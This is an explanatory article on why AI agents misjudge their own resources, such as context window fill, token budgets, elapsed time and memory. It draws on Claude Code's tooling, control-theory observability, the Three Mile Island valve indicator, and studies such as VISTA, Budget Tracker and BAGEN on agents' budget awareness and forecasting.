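# Why AI agents that can see their own metrics still misjudge their own state

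## What an agent can see of its own state, and what it has to infer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A coding agent, for instance, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the error messages. The programs the model can call are its tools. The software around the model is its harness, which runs the tools, builds the prompt (the text the model receives at each step) and enforces any limits. The operator is the person or team responsible for running the agent.

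Long jobs use up money, memory, disk space and context window space. An agent's state here means how much of these it has left and whether the processes it depends on are healthy, which together determine what it can still do. Developers increasingly give agents figures for these things, but an agent can still misjudge its state, partly because of the figures and partly because of the agent itself.

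### Tokens, context windows and telemetry

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. The smaller size holds about 500 pages of text, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Everything in a request counts toward the window: standing instructions, earlier messages, tool results, images, tool descriptions, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the input alone is too large, the request fails with an error. Even below that limit, accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows,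 an effect called context rot. The usual remedy is compaction, which frees space by replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary.

The visible conversation is a poor guide to how full the context window is. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. About 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool listings load before the user types anything. The user's request takes 45 tokens. Reading one source file then adds 2,400 tokens, but the user sees only a single line recording that the agent read it. The simulated session ends in compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary 12% as long and removes the full tool outputs.

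Telemetry is data that a running system emits about itself. Google Cloud divides it in the standard way into logs, which record events and errors; metrics, which track quantities such as delay and token use; and traces, which record the path of execution through the linked steps of one job. Software teams built all three for people reading dashboards. Whether the agent also receives any of this data is a separate design decision that is easy to overlook.

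### A figure on the user's screen

Claude Code's status line is a bar at the bottom of the terminal. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code passes session data to a script the user chooses and displays whatever the script prints. The data include the percentage of the context window in use and an estimate of the session's cost. The script runs on the user's machine and consumes no tokens, so its output isn't part of the text sent to the model.

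In 2026 a developer who writes as Really Him published *context-awareness*, a plugin to close this gap. According to its documentation, Claude Code shows the user a context budget, but "Claude itself does not see it." If a user asked the model how full its context window was, it would give a guess that mostly tracked the number of turns. Really Him's *Using the Claude Code Status Line as a Data Source* explains the workaround. A small script that passes the context percentage to the status line also copies it to a file. Hooks, which are programs that Claude Code runs at set moments such as after a tool call, then read the file and add a line to the model's prompt.

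This is one developer's account, not backed by measurements, and it was a little too broad even when new. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, do receive a running count of tokens, with the total given at the start and the tokens used and remaining given after each tool call. But the claim still largely holds. Anthropic had begun moving Claude Code subscribers from Sonnet 4.5 to its successor on 5 March 2026, and it has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. According to Anthropic's documentation, which is recent enough to list a model from November 2026, none of its other models receives this count, though developers can set an explicit token allowance for some of them.

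However, in April 2026 *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list that the software company Piebald extracts from the program's code, included two short reminders to the model, one about token usage and one about a dollar budget. The list does not include the conditions for sending them. Claude Code can therefore give the model these figures, and may do so in some settings.

### From a reading to an action

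A metric can help an agent only if it exists, reaches the agent, and measures what the agent thinks it measures. The agent then has to infer its state from the metric, predict how that state will change, and act on the prediction. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

Some figures are missing. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's detailed token counts are empty until the first response arrives, and empty or zero again after a manual compaction until the next request. The second gap comes just when the amount of free space has changed most. Really Him found that the session logs record token counts for the previous turn but no running total for the session. A user of Google's coding environment Antigravity complained in a feature request, *Visual Alert to Prevent "Prompt is too long" Error*, that the agent gave no warning before it crashed with a prompt of 203,669 tokens,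 over the maximum of 200,000.

A figure can also fail to reach the model for less obvious reasons. In Claude Code, when a hook runs successfully after a tool call, its standard output goes to a debug log. Only text in one particular output field enters the model's context, according to Anthropic. A developer could write a hook that reports correct numbers and not notice that the agent never receives them.

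An agent can also misread a metric because it doesn't know exactly what the number measures. The status line's percentage counts only input tokens as of the last response, so a separate command that also estimates newer messages can show a higher figure. For organisations that set spending limits through a gateway, the dollar amounts are estimates from token counts, and Anthropic warns that they can be about five minutes older than the percentage beside them. These discrepancies are small, but a larger one came to light in April 2026, when, as claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) reports, an update corrected the gauge for the model Opus 4.7. Claude Code had been dividing by 200,000 tokens, although the model's window held a million. A session with 150,000 tokens would have read 75% full when it was 15% full, and an agent could not have detected the error from the percentage alone. The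 harness used the same wrong denominator, so it compacted sessions too early.

A reading may even belong to a different agent. The script in captivus's *Claude Code Context Window Monitor*, which has the same purpose as Really Him's plugin, writes the percentage to one fixed file, so two sessions on the same machine would overwrite each other's figure. Giving each session its own file does not solve the problem, according to a bug report summarised in SynapseAI's *Expose session_id and context_window usage to the AI model*. The model has no access to its own session identifier, so it opens the most recently changed file, which may belong to another session if several are running.

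An agent with a correct, current reading of 70% still has to infer whether the remaining space is enough for the remaining work, and whether its own accuracy has already begun to suffer. The *context-awareness* plugin supplies a handwritten interpretation, with a label and advice for each range. From 70% the agent should save its work often, and from 80% it should assume that its judgement is probably degrading. Really Him wrote and revised most of this advice by asking Claude whether it was helpful, so the thresholds are only sensible guesses. They substitute for budget awareness, the ability to estimate during a task how much more of its budget the task will use and whether the agent can still finish it. A model may be poor at this even with an accurate gauge.

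Projecting how many tool calls remain adds another error. The plugin divides the unused percentage of the window by the average percentage that each call has used so far. In its worked example, the window is 32% full and calls have averaged 0.38%, so the agent has (100 − 32) / 0.38, or about 179, calls left. But calls vary widely in size. In Anthropic's simulation, on a window of 200,000 tokens, the largest file read took 1.2% of the window and a text search took 0.3%. The same 68% would cover about 57 such reads or 227 such searches. The number of calls left depends on what the agent does next, which it may not have decided. *context-awareness* calls the number "a planning aid, not a contract" and adds that the average is briefly wrong after every compaction.

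The last step is to act, and an agent that knows its position can still do the wrong thing. The plugin's notices are advisory, so a model can read one and then open a huge file anyway. A model can also make the opposite error, called context anxiety, and wrap up work early because it believes its window is nearly full. An agent often has good ways to save space. In the simulation, it hands a research question to a subagent, a helper with a separate context window, which reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420 tokens.

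### What readings can reveal in principle

For any given mistake, it would help to know whether the agent could have avoided it with the readings it had. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, has had an exact version of this question since 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability. A system is observable if its outputs, followed over time, are enough to determine its internal state. This depends on the system and its sensors, not on how clever the observer is.

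Software engineers use "observability" more loosely. *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026), a post by Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, contrasts it with monitoring. Monitoring means watching metrics chosen in advance and raising an alert when one crosses a threshold, while observability means having recorded enough about a system to answer questions nobody thought of beforehand. Both Kálmán's use and the engineers' concern how far one can work out a system's internal state from its outputs, but Kálmán's has the advantage that one can calculate this for simple systems.

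Take a system that changes in steps. Write its state as a list of n numbers, x, and suppose that each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A, while the instruments report y, which is x multiplied by another fixed matrix C:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The first reading is then C times the starting state, the second is CA times it, and the third is CA² times it. Each reading gives an equation for the same unknown starting state. The rank of the matrix with rows C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹ is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. If the rank equals n, there are as many independent equations as unknowns, so the readings determine the starting state. If the rank is lower, some different starting states produce identical readings. More readings don't help, because every later row is a combination of the first n.

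Suppose an agent monitors the memory use of the machine it runs on, where a faulty process is leaking memory, meaning that it keeps taking up more and never releases any. The state consists of the memory in use, m, and the amount the leak adds at each step, r. The agent has a meter only for m. At each step, m becomes m + r and r stays the same. The first row of the observability matrix is (1, 0), because the meter reads only m. The second is (1, 1), because the next reading is m + r. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, which equals the number of unknowns, and the system is observable. The agent can therefore calculate the leak from two readings, although no meter measures it. If the meter shows 500 megabytes and then 512, the leak is 12 megabytes a step, and a machine with a limit of 2,000 megabytes will run out 124 steps after the second reading.

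If a second process also leaks, the state becomes (m, r₁, r₂), and m grows by r₁ + r₂ at each step. The rows are now (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). The third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank stays at 2 while the number of unknowns rises to 3. Growth of 12 megabytes a step could come from a leak of 12 in the first process and none in the second, 6 in each, or none in the first and 12 in the second. The meter would show the same numbers in all three cases, so an agent can't tell which process leaks from the readings, however many it takes.

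The agent can still recover the sum r₁ + r₂, so it can forecast when memory will run out just as accurately as before. But it cannot use these readings for root-cause analysis, which is tracing symptoms in telemetry back to the fault that produced them, so it does not know which process to restart.

The two leaks can be separated with another meter or an experiment. A meter on the first process's own growth adds the row (0, 1, 0), which raises the rank to 3. Alternatively, if the agent pauses the first process for a step, the next rise in memory is r₂ alone. An agent with permission to intervene can therefore learn things that a passive reader of the same dashboard cannot, though intervening disturbs the system. Unlike this model, real machines have noisy readings and leaks that come and go, so in practice even a single leak would take more than two readings to measure. More readings from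 the same meter would solve that problem, but they would not separate two steady leaks.

An agent can therefore misjudge its state in two ways that look alike from outside. It may state a fact that can't be recovered from its readings, in which case it is guessing, however confident it sounds. Or it may fail to infer a fact that does follow from them. An agent that restarts the wrong one of two leaking processes may have reasoned well until it had to pick one. But an agent that watches memory climb from 500 to 512 to 524 and is surprised when the machine runs out has failed to make an inference that the readings support. Before blaming the instruments or the model, one has to ask what an ideal reasoner could have concluded from the same data.

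### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Human operators have made both kinds of error at once. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that turns to steam and carries the reactor's heat away. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Coolant escaped through it until operators shut another valve further down the line, about two hours and twenty-two minutes later according to the website btw.media.

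A light in the control room showed only that an electrical command to close the valve had been sent, but it made the valve appear shut. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, and the light then made the same failure harder to notice. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

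Nobody could have known the valve's position from the light alone, but there were other signs that coolant was still escaping. btw.media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump there and falling coolant pressure. Together these pointed to an open valve. The operators had never had specific training in the danger of coolant reaching its boiling point in the core, and they did not recognise what it meant when this happened. A sensor on the valve would have helped them, and so would a better understanding of the readings they already had.

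An agent can mistake a command's success for the result it wanted. On Unix-like systems, for example, the standard command for ending a process returns success once the system has sent the signal to stop, but the process may ignore that signal and keep using memory. An agent that records "process stopped" because the command succeeded has only inferred that the process ended. It could check by listing the processes that are still running.

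People disagree about the remedy, roughly according to which failure they consider the main one. Some think agents will manage their resources sensibly if they actually receive accurate, current figures about themselves. Others think agents misjudge what the figures mean, so models need to get better at estimating, forecasting and diagnosing. A third group would not rely on the agent's picture of itself, and thinks limits must be enforced from outside by a harness that stops the agent at a fixed point and alarms that go to a human operator.

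## The view that agents need better instruments

On this view, agents need better instruments because a model can work out little about its own resources unaided. Elapsed time is the clearest example, because tokens carry no record of how long they took to produce. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) describes 200 tokens of code that might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. The text is the same either way, so elapsed time is unobservable from it in Kálmán's sense, and a cleverer model would be no better at recovering it.

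Garikaparthi asked four models to predict, before each of 68 tasks, how many seconds it would take. The median prediction was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, while the predictions of two small open models had no clear relation to the true durations. In 11 pairs of tasks, the one labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of these pairs, which suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty. Estimates made afterwards were not much better. After six longer jobs that involved tools, GPT-4o said "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes. Newer models have surpassed all four, but they would still need a clock to measure how long a task takes.

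Unlike the time, a token count can be worked out from text the model already has, but models still estimate it badly. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 50 prompts and asked how many tokens each prompt contained. On long prompts the guesses clustered at a few recurring values, such as 9,800 and 10,400. Inserting a true count partway through the prompt improved the guesses, and it helped more the closer it was to the question. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) had models solve a disk-moving puzzle and then estimate the length of their own answers. The estimates were about 24% too high where the model had shown context anxiety and 19% too low where it had not. In both studies the models had the information and failed to infer the length from it, but a printed count would fix these errors as easily as a clock fixes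 errors about time.

A few researchers have tested whether models can detect properties of their own computation. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), quantized models, whose parameters are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory, could not reliably answer when asked whether anything was wrong with them or how many bits their parameters used. Training may give models some of this ability. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) trained models to predict, as they write, how much longer an answer will run and how likely it is to succeed. A figure in the prompt can also help. In *Neural Garbage Collection* (2026), a model had to discard a percentage of its working memory as it reasoned. Stating that percentage in the prompt, in both training and use, reduced the loss of accuracy when memory was tight.

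### How VISTA shows an agent its context

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, offer the most developed version of this view. They think capable models already know how to manage a crowded context window, because their training text is full of people taking notes, filing things and looking them up again. In their view, the models lack only the figures they need to do it. Their system, VISTA (Visible Internal State for Tool Agents), supplies those figures through the harness, so it works with existing models and needs no training.

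VISTA first divides the agent's history into blocks, one for each message or tool result. Each block has a fixed identifier, so the agent can refer to a single search result or spreadsheet.

It then adds a dashboard to the prompt. The dashboard has a bar for the total budget at the top and one row per block below it, giving the block's approximate size in tokens, its age, its type and whether it is visible or archived. The harness redraws the dashboard after every tool result and enforces the limit using the same token estimates that the agent sees. The dashboard is small, peaking at about 340 tokens in one set of runs.

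When space runs short, the agent can archive blocks by naming them and writing a short summary. VISTA saves their exact text to a file and leaves the summary in the prompt, with the file's location and size. If the agent later needs a detail, it uses its ordinary tools to read the whole file or only the relevant lines. As a job grows, the agent can bundle archives into larger ones. If it archives something it still needs, it can usually recover the text with one extra file read, whereas ordinary compaction may lose any detail that the summary omits.

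If the next prompt would exceed the budget, VISTA enters overflow mode. The agent loses its ordinary tools and can only archive or delete blocks until the prompt fits. As a last safeguard, the harness can itself move bulky tool results out of the prompt or reject a new result that is too big. VISTA is therefore more than an instrument, because the harness forces the agent to remove blocks, although the agent chooses which ones.

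### Reading the dashboard

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models lack this information. They took transcripts from 29 runs, cut each one off just before the agent first archived anything, and removed every token count. They then asked four models how large the transcript was, how large four of its blocks were, and which of two blocks was larger. They repeated the questions with the dashboard in the prompt.

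| Model | Median error, total size (without → with dashboard) | Median error, block size (without → with) | Correct comparisons (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 0% | 37% → 2% | 67% → 83% |
| GLM-5 | 48% → 0% | 35% → 0% | 73% → 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 75% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 68% → 100% |

The comparisons cover only the hard cases, pairs in which the larger block was at most twice the size of the smaller. Without the dashboard, the models' median error in estimating the total ranged from 43 to 84%. The largest error came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models that Anthropic supplied with running token counts. An agent that misjudges its context by this much can't know whether it has room for another large file.

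### Results on long tasks

The main trial used LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks in which an agent works with material such as spreadsheets, emails and course records while tool results accumulate in its context. Every set-up below ran Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 128,000 tokens. ReAct is a basic agent loop that keeps adding to the prompt until the harness has to trim it. Claude Code here means Anthropic's harness with Gemini as the model.

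| Set-up | Who chooses what to move | Dashboard | Exact recovery | Tasks solved (of 75) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | harness | no | no | 17 | 3.51 million |
| VISTA without dashboard | agent | no | yes | 28 | 5.25 million |
| Claude Code | agent | no | partly | 32 | 6.72 million |
| Automatic archiving | fixed rule | no | yes | 33 | 2.73 million |
| VISTA without recovery | agent | yes | no | 34 | 2.99 million |
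| VISTA | agent | yes | yes | 38 | 2.86 million |

The agent completed ten fewer tasks without the dashboard, although it could still archive and recover material as before. Over the 75 tasks, the agent with the dashboard archived 69 times and recovered 105 times. Recoveries can outnumber archives because the agent can read one archive repeatedly. In a task about hockey schedules, for example, it archived five times and read the files 17 times. Without the dashboard, it archived 255 times and recovered only 57 times. Xu and colleagues also tried rewording the archive instructions and redrawing the dashboard as a status board, and neither made much difference. The agent seems to benefit from the information itself, however the harness presents it.

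As one would expect, VISTA's advantage over ReAct was also larger when more material piled up. With little material, VISTA solved 86.7% of the tasks and ReAct 84.0%. At the 128,000-token setting, VISTA solved 50.7% and ReAct 22.7%. If VISTA helped by making the agent more careful in general, it should have helped noticeably on the easy version as well.

Removing the dashboard also lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 58.0% to 50.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, which sets research questions over a fixed collection of documents, and from 73.3% to 68.5% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, removing exact recovery had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 43.3%.

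The LOCA-Bench results for automatic archiving weaken the case for better instruments. With a fixed archiving rule that it neither saw nor controlled, an agent solved 33 tasks, five more than an agent that made its own archiving choices without a dashboard. The rule gained 16 tasks over ReAct, compared with VISTA's 21, so a developer could get most of the benefit on this benchmark without showing the agent anything. The rule helped much less on BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 45.3%, compared with 39.3% for ReAct and 58.0% for VISTA, perhaps because it is harder to predict which evidence a research question will need.

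The LOCA-Bench scores are also noisy, since most set-ups had a single run per task. VISTA ran out of time on 20 tasks and Claude Code hit errors on 22, and all of these counted as failures. VISTA solved 13 tasks that Claude Code did not, and Claude Code solved 7 that VISTA did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The evidence for the dashboard is stronger, because removing it hurt performance on all three benchmarks.

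### How much information an agent needs

Xu and colleagues back up the experiments with two mathematical results. The simpler one is about recovering information. Suppose an agent has seen N blocks of k random bits each, its prompt can hold only B bits, and someone then asks it to reproduce one block exactly. Without an archive, its chance of success is at most B/(Nk) + 1/k. If the blocks together hold ten times as much as the prompt and each is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 10.1%. An agent with an archive can succeed every time if its list of files and the block it needs fit in the prompt. Ordinary prose is easier to compress than random bits, but account numbers and web addresses are not much easier.

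The second result, the information–recovery tradeoff, concerns choosing what to archive. An agent has n blocks in its context. One is large, with L tokens, and the agent will never need it again. The others have ℓ tokens each, and the agent will need all of them. The prompt is L tokens over its limit. The agent can fix this by archiving just the large block, or by archiving κ = L/ℓ of the small blocks and later recovering every one. After each step, it learns only whether the prompt is still too long.

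Let Z be the number of needed blocks that the agent archives, and let I be the information it has, in bits, about which block is the large one. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. If κ is a whole number, at least 2 and less than n/2, then the average value of Z satisfies

E[Z] ≥ κ × (1 − (I + 1)/ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ)/κ).

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero.

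The proof treats the first κ blocks that the agent would archive as a shortlist. Fano's inequality, a standard result on how well anyone can guess from limited information, implies that the shortlist contains the large block with probability at most (I + 1)/ν. If the large block is not on the shortlist, the agent archives κ needed blocks before the prompt fits. The bound is κ times the smallest possible probability of this happening.

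If one of an agent's 264 blocks has 16,000 tokens and the rest have 2,000 each, then κ = 16,000/2,000 = 8 and ν = log₂(256/8) = log₂ 32 = 5. An agent with no information about size archives at least 8 × (1 − 1/5) = 6.4 needed blocks on average. With 2 bits of information about size, the minimum average is 8 × (1 − 3/5) = 3.2. A full list of sizes supplies log₂ 264 ≈ 8 bits, enough to identify the large block, so the agent archives no needed blocks.

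These minimums understate how many needed blocks an uninformed agent would typically archive. Choosing at random, it would archive about 7.9 on average. If a 2-bit hint narrowed the large block's location to one quarter of the list, an agent choosing at random within that quarter would still archive about 7.5. A hint that vague helps very little here, whereas an exact list of sizes solves the whole problem.

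But the theorem assumes that the agent can do without the largest block, which isn't always true in real tasks. In one LOCA-Bench run, the dashboard showed that an export of an email inbox was the largest block. The agent archived it, then needed its exact text for the final step. This did no harm because the agent could recover the text exactly. But the dashboard had shown only how much space archiving the export would free, not whether the agent would still need it.

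Real models can also judge size to some extent without the dashboard. They picked the larger of two similar blocks 67 to 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and a block eight times as large as its neighbours should be easier to spot. The theorem establishes how much a given lack of information hurts, but not how much information a particular model lacks.

### A running count of tool calls

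A much simpler instrument is a count of how many actions the agent has left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a ReAct agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro make up to 100 searches per question on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, but it used only about 14. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 lifted its accuracy only from 10.5% to 12.6%. The agent generally stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck, unaware of how many searches remained.

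The Budget Tracker adds a short notice after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The instructions at the start of the task describe how the agent should behave at each budget level. With at least 70% of the budget left, it should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. With 10 to 30% left, it should send one precise query and open at most one page. The harness still ends the run when the budget for any tool runs out.

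The researchers tested three models on three sets of search questions, with a limit of 100 calls per tool, and averaged the results over three runs. Accuracy rose with the tracker in all nine comparisons, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points, though some of these gains are within the variation between runs. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker scored 12.8% on BrowseComp, about the same as the plain agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. The agent with the tracker also used a larger share of its calls to open pages, while the plain agent relied more on search snippets.

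The tracker had a much bigger effect in a coding test. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing faults in real software projects, Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 50 tool calls solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using almost the same number of calls on average (46.0 and 45.7). With a limit of 70, it solved 63.0% without the tracker and 70.0% with it. The agent without the tracker improved steeply whenever it had more calls, so the limit was probably cutting off many of its runs before it had finished. An agent that can see the limit approaching has a chance to finish a repair before reaching it. On the search questions, the agent without the tracker rarely reached the larger limits, and the tracker made less difference.

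These results do not isolate the effect of the figures, because the tracker combines them with advice. An agent might do better just by following the advice to send several queries at first and fewer later. Liu and colleagues did not test the figures and the advice separately. Their more elaborate system, BATS, also uses the remaining budget to plan searches, check answers and decide when to abandon a line of inquiry. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp score to 24.6%, compared with 14.6% for the tracker alone. BATS cost about $1.10 per question, against 10 cents for the plain agent, but it still beat repeated runs of the plain agent that used the same number of tool calls.

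### Reading a figure and using it

The main objection to the instruments view is that agents may read a gauge correctly and still not know what to do about it. VISTA's most striking result, the fall in error to zero, is open to this objection because the models only had to copy the transcript's total size from the prompt. When they had to find and compare two numbers to decide which block was larger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 83% of the time and GLM-5 only 88%. Claude also returned badly formatted answers slightly more often than the others, which may explain part of its shortfall. Even so, comparing two sizes is about the easiest use of the dashboard.

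In real decisions, the agent also has to judge what it will need later, which the dashboard doesn't show, and how much space the remaining work will take. Models are bad at estimating that space. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked models to predict how many tokens they would use on coding tasks before starting them, and every model tested tended to guess too low.

The ablation is the best answer to the objection because it tests whether agents use the dashboard. An agent that merely copied figures would not have solved ten more tasks with the dashboard than without it. But reading ability does not explain why some models benefited more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the dashboard perfectly on all three questions, yet it and GLM-5 gained the least from VISTA. Xu and colleagues predict that the dashboard will do little for a model with little skill at managing context, and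 they accept that an agent can misread it or archive something it needs. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a system that lets a model edit its own context directly. On a set of coding tasks with a 32,000-token limit, a 27-billion-parameter model typically kept its context below 18,000 tokens. A 9-billion-parameter model with the same controls made no edits in half of the tasks and typically let its context grow to about 30,000 tokens.

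Xu and colleagues also compared instruments with training on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 13.3% on BrowseComp-Plus with neither. VISTA without any training raised the score to 20.0%. Training the model to manage its context on similar questions helped more, raising the score to 27.3% without VISTA and 31.3% with it. Training on GAIA instead helped less than VISTA alone, raising the score to 17.3%, while GAIA training and VISTA together raised it to 21.3%.

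Agents most plainly need an instrument for tracking elapsed time, but even there an instrument does not fully solve the problem. An agent that checked a fast-changing fact an hour ago should probably check it again, and it needs a clock to know that an hour has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) added timestamps to the messages in a conversation and compared agents' decisions about using tools with the choices people preferred. Even with the timestamps, the agents' decisions did not match people's preferences.

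## The view that agents misjudge what the readings mean

An agent that has spent 60,000 of its 100,000 tokens can calculate that it has 40,000 left. Whether it should carry on, ask for a larger budget or give up depends on whether the rest of the job will take 20,000 tokens or 80,000, which no meter shows. On this view, agents go wrong when they forecast the remaining work, and better figures will not help much until models get better at judging what they imply.

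### A test with the meter in view

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast their remaining usage when they are shown their usage so far. An agent first does a task with no budget limit while the researchers record each turn and its usage. They then replay the recording to the same model, stopping after every turn except the last. At each stop, the prompt lists what the completed turns used and states a total limit. The model must give a range for how much the remaining work will use, or answer "impossible" if it thinks the run can no longer succeed within the limit. A ten-turn run yields nine forecasts, which the researchers can check against what the rest of the run actually used.

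The researchers replayed recordings because forecasting uses tokens, so a model that forecast while it worked would add to the usage it was trying to predict. Every prompt also gave the usage and the limit, so the models' errors can't be explained by a lack of those figures. Xu and colleagues found that models misjudge the size of their own context when no dashboard shows it.

On runs that succeeded, a range from *lo* to *hi* earns a score that depends on the true remaining cost, R:

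score = 1 − (hi − lo)/R, if R lies within the range and the range is narrower than R

score = 0 otherwise

Suppose 10,000 tokens remain. A forecast of 8,000–12,000 contains the true figure and is 4,000 wide, so it scores 1 − 4,000/10,000 = 0.6. A forecast of 4,000–8,000 is just as narrow but too low, so it scores 0. A forecast of 5,000–15,000 contains the true figure but is as wide as that figure, so it also scores 0. Answering "impossible" on a run that later succeeds scores 0 too.

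Even an ideal forecaster would score well below 1, because the number of tokens still needed depends partly on chance. If that number were equally likely to be anything from 5,000 to 10,000, the best range to give would be about 6,400–10,000, which would contain the true number 72% of the time and score 0.40 on average.

### Optimism about remaining cost

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that take several searches. SWE-bench is the coding benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn. In Warehouse, which uses sales data from a real electronics distributor, the agent runs a firm that must reach a cash target within limits on time, storage and spending.

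In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of tasks the model completed. The second is how often, on successful runs, the model's forecast range contained the true cost. Warehouse has no completion rate of its own.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse (ranges only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% / 30.3% | 75.8% / 23.1% | 56.2% / 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% / 22.3% | 71.1% / 36.5% | 51.6% / 45.1% | 17.3% |
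| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 53.9% / 20.7% | 39.1% / 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% / 44.3% | 68.0% / 21.4% | 35.2% / 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 10.8% | 17.3% |

Most of the predicted ranges missed the true cost, and in all 20 pairings of model and environment, the true cost was above the range more often than below it. Unpredictability alone doesn't explain this pattern, because a forecaster facing an uncertain cost should miss about as often on either side. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, while the two Claude models came closest to an even balance. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones.

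The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The models failed on 1,094 runs across the four environments, and in about half of these they never answered "impossible".

Some of these errors may be errors only in hindsight, because Lin and colleagues labelled each stopping point by how the recorded run ended, and the same agent might have succeeded from that point on another attempt. If its chance of success was still 60%, "feasible" was the better answer even though the run later failed. But hindsight can't explain the worst cases. Qwen3 solved only 9 of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, so failure was by far the safer prediction at almost any point, yet in 86 of its 119 failed runs it never predicted failure.

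The agent that completed the most tasks was often not the best forecaster. Opus completed the most tasks on SWE-bench, but GPT-5.2's ranges were right more often. On Search-R1, Opus again completed the most tasks, but Sonnet's ranges were right most often. On Sokoban, Opus led on both measures. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they use this number for different pairs of quantities in different parts of the paper. The figures in the table above give a correlation of about 0.44 between completing tasks and giving correct ranges. With only 15 data points, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in ten. The data therefore show that a capable agent can forecast badly, but they are too few to show that the two skills are separate.

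A straight-line projection provides a baseline for judging the forecasts. If an agent has spent C in k of T turns, its projected remaining spending is (C/k) × T − C. For a firm that has spent $200,000 after 4 of 12 turns, that is another $400,000. Lin and colleagues tried this on Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed. The models usually beat the projection at predicting storage, especially early on, so they do understand something about how a job unfolds. Their advantage is probably due to the warehouse starting empty and goods taking weeks to arrive. An early projection therefore underestimates stock, while a model can read in the transcript what the firm has ordered. For spending, the projection was often as accurate as the models.

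Lin and colleagues limited how much the models could reason by setting reasoning to low or off and capping each answer at 800 tokens. All five models also now have successors. These error sizes may therefore be out of date, but other researchers have found similar weaknesses with different methods.

### Predicting tokens before the start

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* tested whether eight models, working as coding agents, could predict how many tokens a software repair would take before they started it. The models could first explore the project and run its tests, and they made three predictions for each of 500 tasks. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. The models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, where predictions stayed small even when actual use ran into the millions.

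Input tokens are hard to predict because the model processes its history again at every call. If a job starts with L tokens of context and each call adds g more, n calls consume nL + g × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With L = 8,000 and g = 2,000, 20 calls consume 540,000 tokens and 40 calls consume 1,880,000. Doubling the calls multiplies the total by about 3.5, so anyone who assumes that token use grows in proportion to the number of calls will guess too low. But this can't fully explain the optimism, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each turn and still found optimistic estimates.

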